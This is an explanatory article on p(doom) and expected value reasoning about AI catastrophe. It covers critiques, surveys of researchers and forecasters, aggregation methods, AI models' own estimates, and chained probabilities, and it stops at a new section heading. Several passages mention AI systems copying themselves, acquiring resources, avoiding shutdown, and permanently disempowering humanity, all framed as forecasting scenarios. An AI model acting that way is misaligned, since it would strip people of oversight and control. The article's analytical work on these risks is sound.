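# Expected value reasoning about AI catastrophe and the charge that it is a gambler's logic

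## What the calculation is and what critics mean by gambling

Expected value reasoning is a way of choosing under uncertainty. For each action, a person lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the products, then prefers the action with the highest total. Many people who work on AI apply this method to the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They call the probability of such a disaster p(doom). Because the loss would be so large, even a small reduction in p(doom) has a high expected value. Some of these people conclude that AI development should slow down, and others that they should build it themselves. Critics call this a gambler's logic, and they mean several different things by that.

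The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. On September 8, Hubinger replied to a post on X by Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. He agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the exchange the next day, and his statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His concern was future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported, and did not explain how later ones would kill everybody.

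Coxon's post had over 150 million views by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). Another Fortune article (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. One difference, according to that article, was that Hubinger had publicly backed the claim and put a number on it while still in his job.

The number drew much of the criticism. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, asked AI company employees to keep warning people but leave out the percentages. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, found some truth in that suspicion, but also quoted the Anthropic researcher Drake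 Thomas, who insisted that he and his colleagues were simply scared.

### Credence, expected value and expected utility

A probability can be a frequency or a credence (a degree of belief). If an insurer counts 30 fires a year among 10,000 houses, the yearly frequency is 0.3%. Someone who gives a candidate a 20% chance of winning next year's election is stating a credence, since that election will happen only once. The 20% means that they would be equally willing to bet on the candidate or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

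Every p(doom) is a credence. Gold objects that Hubinger's 10% rests on no data, model or observation, though he grants that putting numbers on uncertain beliefs can help people compare and revise them. Some who offer numbers describe them similarly. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anybody who produces such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. So both sides largely agree about what kind of number this is, but disagree about whether it should go into a calculation at all.

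The calculation itself is short. If the possible outcomes of an action have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and values v₁, v₂ and so on, its expected value is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A ticket with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 and a 90% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $100. A person who goes by expected value alone will pay up to $100 for it.

When large amounts of money are at stake, most people are more cautious than someone who maximizes expected money, and expected utility allows for their caution. It uses the same calculation but replaces money with how much each outcome matters to the person (its utility), which may grow more slowly than money. Suppose someone owns $10,000 and their utility is the square root of their wealth. A coin toss would leave them with $22,500 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss would raise their expected wealth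 to $11,250 but lower their expected utility from 100 (√10,000) to 75 (half of √22,500). They would refuse it even though they accept every probability in it.

Whether lives should be treated like dollars here is a separate question. For someone who thinks the last million deaths in a disaster are as bad as the first million, expected utility and expected lives saved rank the options the same way.

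### Gowers's calculation

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives a short example of the calculation. He had agreed to sit on the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman was setting up. Gowers explained that he had joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be. But he wrote that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

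He does not write out the multiplication. With about 8.3 billion people alive, it is

0.001 × 8,300,000,000 = 8,300,000 lives.

An expected value calculation about AI catastrophe uses the probability of the disaster, how much an action would reduce that probability, and the value of what would be lost.

The probability of extinction, or p(doom), matters less than the public argument about it suggests. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9% saves 8.3 million lives in expectation, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.9%. p(doom) only limits how large the cut can be, because nobody can take a tenth of a percentage point off a risk smaller than that. It would matter much more if "0.1%" meant a thousandth of the existing risk. At a p(doom) of 10%, a thousandth of the risk is 0.01 percentage points, worth 830,000 lives; at 1% it is worth 83,000. On that reading, Gowers's figure of eight million would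 be right only if extinction were nearly certain without the reduction, so he must mean percentage points.

The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the reduction, which Gowers introduces with an "if" and does not estimate. A critic who accepted Hubinger's 10% could still doubt that a group of mathematicians would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, or even a hundredth, and a smaller reduction would shrink the result in proportion.

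The figure of eight million measures what would be lost by counting people now alive, each equally, but the loss could be valued in other ways. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a formula in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He remarks that the largest possible exposure would include all human life until the sun burns out. Using that value instead of 8.3 billion makes the product enormously larger without any change in the evidence about AI.

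In the simplest case, "eight million lives in expectation" means a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mathematicians' work saves everyone and a 999 in 1,000 chance that it changes nothing. Neither outcome is eight million people saved, but expected value reasoning treats the prospect as equal to saving 8.3 million people for certain.

Gowers's sum is also one-sided, because it leaves out what the work costs and what else the same people might have done. If the proposal were to slow AI down, a fuller sum would also have to count the good that AI might do. A developer can therefore use the same arithmetic to argue for going ahead, since large enough benefits can give that choice the higher expected value despite a substantial p(doom).

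### Why two people's p(doom) may not be comparable

Two people who put p(doom) at 10% and 80% may sharply disagree, but their figures can also differ because they answered different questions. They may have different outcomes or deadlines in mind, or different assumptions about what happens before then.

Estimates differ most visibly in the outcome they cover. Scribner notes that some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk defines the term as extinction alone. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems at Anthropic, wrote during the September exchange of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asked what outcomes those would be. The choice of outcome can change the estimate a lot. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*,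 an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major AI lab put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85%.

Wright reports that Hubinger earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That is compatible with the ">10%" Hubinger gave in September, which is only a lower bound. The 80% had no ten-year limit, and an existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over what happens to them.

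People drop or change deadlines when they repeat these estimates. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which means 2030. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's words correctly but, a few lines later, turns them into a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030". The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attaches the 10% to the same year. On the artificial assumption that the danger is the same every year, 10% over ten years works out at about 1.05% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 requires about 2.4% a year, more than twice as much. If the 1.05% continued, the total by the end of the century would be about 54%, so a person could consistently give both 10% and 54% as estimates for different periods.

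Other estimates have no deadline. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability that AI extinguishes humanity between one in five and one in three without giving dates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. Harford concedes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Specifying the outcome and the date would still let two forecasters find out whether they disagree.

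| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, earlier | about 80% | existential risk from AI | none given | Wright |
| Anonymous alignment researcher | 25% | human extinction | 2100 | AI Impacts |
| The same researcher | 85% | permanent disempowerment | 2100 | AI Impacts |
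| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | AI extinguishes humanity | none given | Pinker |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |

Conditions are harder to spot, because speakers often leave them out. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the week of Hubinger's post, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. To turn this conditional claim into a p(doom), one has to multiply its probability by the chance that the condition is met. Someone who sees a 50% chance of disaster given superintelligence, and a 40% chance that anyone builds it before the deadline, should answer 50% to "what if we build it?" and 20% to "will this happen?" (leaving aside other routes to disaster).

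Estimates also differ in whether they assume that people will try hard to prevent the disaster, which directly affects calculations like Gowers's. If a person's 10% already assumes a large safety effort, the value of that effort is the difference between 10% and the risk without it, which cannot be calculated from the 10% alone.

### Three charges under one word

Critics who call this reasoning gambling have three complaints, which apply to different people and call for different answers. None of the three involves the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of losses makes a win due.

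One is that the reasoner is buying a lottery ticket, letting a remote chance of a vast payoff decide everything. Because the calculation multiplies the chance by the payoff, Gowers's reduction could be 10,000 times smaller, at one chance in ten million, and the result would still be 830 lives. If that looks too small to act on, counting future generations will make it large again. Critics usually compare this reasoning to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. The technology site Techdirt filed *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), an article about researchers' calls for a slowdown, under "Pascal's-AI-wager". The complaint is aimed mainly at people who urge caution, give money or change careers for a small cut in the risk. It depends on the probabilities being tiny, which some of these people dispute.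 Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the risk by comparing AI with past events of similar kinds and concluded that it is not a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger's incredible promise wins because it is so large.

Another complaint concerns repeatedly betting everything until ruin, which can happen even when the odds are good. Imagine a bet that doubles a person's money with probability 60% and takes all of it with probability 40%. Each round multiplies the expected value of their wealth by 1.2, so a person who goes by expected value alone stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, the expected value is about six times the starting sum, but the chance that the person has any money left is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The average comes entirely from the case in which all ten bets win and the stake has grown 1,024-fold. Professional gamblers avoid this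 with rules for sizing bets, such as the Kelly criterion, under which they never stake everything on a bet they might lose.

Critics associate this style of betting with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. He was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, opens the case against the movement by pointing out that it produced him. In AI, the repeated bet would be to keep building more capable systems, with human survival at stake each time.

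The remaining complaint is that the companies are risking other people's lives. Coxon accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and the important word is "our". A person may bet their own $10,000 on a coin toss, but not a neighbour's, even at favourable odds. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still did not know how to make it safe. Few passengers would respond by asking whether the expected value of air travel was positive. Developers have to answer this complaint, and better arithmetic does not settle it, because someone can accept every number in the calculation and still object to having their life risked without permission.

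If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is above 10%, the danger is not a tiny probability, and the comparison with Pascal is a weaker objection to those who urge caution. But a chance that high also makes the complaint about consent much more serious for the company that employs him.

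## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for the probability

Hubinger chose his own wording and deadline when he put the chance of extinction above 10%. Researchers have also collected such figures systematically, by putting a fixed question to AI scientists, experienced forecasters and, recently, AI models. Forecasters call this elicitation. Anyone who does it has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, what deadline to set, how to reward the answers, and how to combine them into one figure.

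These decisions can change the result enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as part of a project it began in 2022. The median answer was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another, which is 750,000 times smaller. Few people already have a number in mind for such an event, so they look to the question for hints.

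### Figures that people volunteer

The best-known estimates come from people who chose which question to answer. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), for example, quotes Hinton in 2023 as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. He later gave an estimate of 10% to 20%. The two estimates may not cover the same outcome or period, so the narrower range is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

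Axios reported Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute contrasts this with a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 from its own panel of experts. The rewording may explain part of that gap, since things can go very badly without humans going extinct.

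Others have given higher figures. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They also list a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and sees about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Alexander also quotes Christiano's "50/50 chance of doom" for the period shortly after AI reaches human level.

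Averaging these figures would make little sense, because they answer different questions. They also come from people who had a reason to speak up, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible is less likely to publish a percentage. Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, says he isn't worried, but Alexander gives no number for him.

### Surveys of AI researchers

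In a survey, everyone at least responds to the same wording. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled people who publish at the top AI venues. The first round had 352 respondents, the 2022 round had 738 and the 2023 round had 2,778. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question, which set no deadline, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the individual answers and found that the middle 90%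 ran from 0% to 70%, so the often-quoted 5% is the median of widely differing estimates.

Grace and her colleagues gave some of the other respondents a version of the question with a 100-year deadline, and asked others about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. All respondents also judged how likely it was that AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts points out that the median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other, and calls the finding robust.

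The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, twice the median for the broader question about AI causing a catastrophe. These answers are inconsistent, because every catastrophe caused by a loss of control over AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the narrower event cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the difference. Naming a mechanism may also have made the disaster easier to imagine. The deadline made no difference to the median, presumably because most respondents thought that if AI were going to cause such a catastrophe, it would do so within a century.

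AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in both 2016 and 2022. The project found that the median was still 5% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Opinion may have changed in the 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. According to Alexander, over half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median on that question was at least double the median on the general question a year before. But Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. Opinion barely moved if "over half" refers to the wording that drew 51%, but it moved a good deal if it refers to the one that drew 38%. Alexander also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research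 to have a higher priority, and guesses that a survey today would find more concern.

Some researchers object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many people refused for Dietterich's reason, the remaining answers would be too high. This effect could be large, because only about 15% of those invited responded, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts replies in its FAQ that 95% of the people who answered at least one question got to the end, so hardly anyone left on reaching the extinction questions. But that figure doesn't account for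 the much larger number of people who never started the survey.

AI researchers can also look unconcerned when a survey asks a different question. When a team at University College London asked them to name their greatest worry, only 3% chose an existential threat from out-of-control AI, fewer than chose malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this result as a corrective to media hype. But a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% can easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The result is therefore compatible with the other survey, which asked for a probability rather than a ranking.

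Changing who answers has a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so it was not a random sample. The organisers list other differences too: they added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of letting people choose any number, and polled more than two years later, when AI was far more capable.

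### Turning many answers into one

The 2023 survey's 5% and 16.2% both summarize the same 1,321 answers. To see how far such summaries can diverge, suppose five people give these probabilities:

0.01%, 0.5%, 5%, 10%, 60%

The mean of the five answers is 15.1%, and the median is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). The five odds are roughly 0.0001, 0.005, 0.053, 0.111 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is about 0.0213, which converts back to a probability of 2.1% (0.0213/1.0213). A journalist could truthfully report that the group sees a risk of 15%, 5% or 2%, depending on the method.

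Each method is sensitive to different answers. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.1%, the geometric mean of odds rises to 3%, and the median stays at 5%. If the least worried person moves from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.8%, but the mean and median don't visibly change. The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratio between answers, so it matters whether someone says one in ten thousand or one in a million, while both are effectively zero when calculating the mean. This sensitivity also makes it fail when anyone answers exactly 0%, as some of the researchers did in 2023, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

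Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what the number is for. Somebody who thinks each of the five respondents is equally likely to have the correct probability should use the mean, because the overall chance of the disaster is then the average of their answers. This is a natural approach for an expected value calculation, and it gives the most alarmed respondents the most influence. Somebody who suspects that the extreme answers are careless will prefer the median. Survey analysts have no settled rule. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 survey's forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, switched to medians but expressed doubt about the choice.

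### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of the surveys above rewarded anyone for a careful answer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do so with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered money for good forecasts and for persuading others. It recruited 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Between June and October, the participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then moved to new teams that mixed the two groups. In the fourth and final stage, each team read the arguments that another team had written up.

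Paying for good forecasts is easy when the answer arrives soon. A standard method is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person who really believes that the probability is q, but reports p, should expect a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

A forecaster's expected penalty is smallest when they report their true credence. If that credence is 10%, they expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting either 0% or 20%.

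The method doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because nobody will settle the bet for decades, and if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to collect. It also works poorly for very small probabilities. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports zero raises their expected penalty by only one millionth, which is too little for anyone to care about.

To score the long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled participants would forecast. The thinking is that if the others are well informed and trying to get it right, the best guess about their answer should be close to the best guess about the truth. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it also rewards agreement with the crowd, because someone who is sure that the others underrate the danger still earns most by predicting their low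 number.

The AI questions drew answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts on AI. Their median forecasts at the end were as follows.

| Outcome | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
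| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', and for extinction by 2030 it was 200 times as high. The estimates also depended heavily on how the disaster was defined. The AI experts gave a 12% probability of a catastrophe by 2100 but 3% for extinction, so a headline could cite either figure for the same group.

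Few participants changed their minds, despite months of contact and money on offer for persuading others, and the experts and superforecasters finished the tournament still far apart on AI. The groups differed socially as well as in expertise and forecasting record, since 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may have joined that movement because they were already worried about AI, or become worried after joining, and we can't tell which from these percentages.

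### Why argument did not close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with a smaller project in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps. The "concerned" camp, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical camp, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

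The project gave moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had never properly listened to each other. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, with a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned. At the end, neither camp had moved substantially towards the other.

Another possibility was that they expected different things from AI in the next few years, in which case their views would soon converge as events unfolded. To test this, the participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100. One of the top questions was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close the gap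 by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The two camps came much closer when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and widened the outcome to extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause one of these, and the concerned gave 40%. Most of the disagreement was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be. The sceptics could easily picture AI harming humanity eventually, but thought that such changes come slowly and that people would have time to respond.

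The institute also found signs of a more general difference in outlook, such as in how much weight people give to arguments about an unprecedented technology when past experience suggests that disasters on this scale are rare. If so, more facts about AI will only partly help resolve the disagreement, because a sceptic and a concerned expert can each fit the same test results into the view they already had.

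### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed, so its figures are out of date. The same institute tracks current opinion through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public.

The panel's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute kept the tournament's definition of a global catastrophe, an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts' median probability that AI causes one was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100. The simpler explanation for the lower figure is that LEAP asks a broader group, including economists, since it would be strange if experts had become less worried while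 AI became much more capable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* breaks these forecasts down by how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans in mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
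|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is more than twelve times as dangerous as the slow one by 2030, and five times as dangerous by mid-century and by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as a tenth of humanity. Some thought that smaller disasters would come first and force governments to act.

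The institute also asked about global catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Panelists who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, a pandemic that starts in an AI-assisted laboratory might count as an AI catastrophe, while another respondent would attribute it to biology.

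To combine the slow and rapid forecasts into an overall figure, readers need to know how likely each scenario is. The institute's questionnaire asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, a summary the institute posted on an effective altruism forum in November 2025, reported the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader of the forum looked up the questionnaire and disputed this interpretation.

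The reader raised two objections. The first was that the scenario closest to what happens may still describe it poorly. In that report's rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. If AI did half of these things by 2030, panelists might still choose "rapid" as the nearest description. The institute accepted this point and said it would correct the wording in a later version.

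The second objection, which the reader put forward with less confidence, was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and also certain that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. That forecaster should answer 25% on the questionnaire, despite giving rapid progress a probability of zero. The objection seems sound as a reading of the question, though many panelists may have ignored the odd phrasing and given their probabilities.

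The difference affects the catastrophe forecasts. With a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it happens, that scenario contributes 2.3 percentage points to the risk by 2100, nearly half of the experts' overall 5%. If the experts' real credence in rapid progress were 10%, the scenario would contribute one point.

### Asking the AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting similar questions to AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which each model in a small group searches the web, chooses which sources to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The institute can ask the models about many more outcomes and dates than a human panel would tolerate. It justifies using them by pointing to short-run questions, on which the best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters.

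The first group consisted of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On September 10 their median probability of a global catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than twice the LEAP experts' medians on a similar question.

The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6%, the middle two forecasts must average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5's is well below them. The mean of the four is 5.25%, so the choice between mean and median hardly matters here, unlike in the survey of researchers. The choice of models matters more, because replacing one of only four can shift the median noticeably.

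The institute also asks how the risk depends on progress over the next six months, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When each model assumed that the best score would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The experts also expect faster progress to be more dangerous.

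Kauk, by contrast, asked almost every available model. On November 6, 2026, he sent the general question from the 2023 researcher survey, word for word, to models on a commercial platform, and repeated each query five times. The exercise cost about $35, and after exclusions he had answers from 241 models by 33 developers.

The models' median answer was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, ahead of an AI race, accidents within organisations and malicious use.

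Kauk argues that these 241 answers more likely repeat views in the models' training data than express independent opinions. The question and its published results may have been in that data, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The narrow spread is also consistent with this, because a model trained on what thousands of people have written may produce something like their average, which developers then shape further through alignment training. He warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. The 10% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, as one would expect of a blend of published figures.

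Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain if models only repeat published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2% at the expensive end. And when models reasoned for longer, their best guess barely moved but the upper end of their stated range rose. Both findings could mean that better models partly assess the danger independently. They could also have other causes, since price is only a rough guide to capability and expensive models may share training data. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models but no higher, so estimates had not risen over time as models became more capable. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes, which would be a much better test than asking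 more models.

His models had no access to the web, whereas AIRO's models search it before every forecast. Searching makes AIRO's figures more current but not independent of human opinion, because a search for the risk of AI catastrophe is likely to turn up people's forecasts, including LEAP's.

### Catastrophes of different sizes

Some surveys find far higher risks because they count much smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports forecasts of whether AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median probability is 62% among the LEAP experts and 70% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe much lower odds than the experts did in the 2022 tournament, but they think serious harm from AI is at least as likely as the experts do.

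*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures that sound even more alarming, but they include much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of leading to "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet its threshold. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%, but LEAP's definition requires over 800 million deaths.

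| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Wave 9 | Experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | Experts | AI-caused death of more than 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | Four AI models | AI-caused death of at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2050 | 1.1% |
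| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| Kauk | 241 AI models | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | none | 10% |

The outcomes in the table can't simply be ranked by severity, because some count only deaths and others also count loss of power. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left eight billion people alive, that would count for Grace and colleagues and for Kauk, but not for LEAP's catastrophe question. A war fought with AI weapons that killed a billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would count for LEAP but not for the researcher survey. A person who expects AI to take over without much killing could therefore consistently answer 1% to LEAP's question and 50% to the researcher survey's. In AIRO, the institute asks the models about human disempowerment separately.

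## Building the probability from a chain of steps

A survey median comes without reasons, so someone who doubts it can only offer a different number. The other common method is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates. Two people who get different results can then look for the step they disagree about.

Each probability has to be conditional, meaning the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have happened. For two events A and B, the rule is

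P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A longer chain just repeats the multiplication. The rule is exact, so any error comes from the probabilities or from the choice of steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

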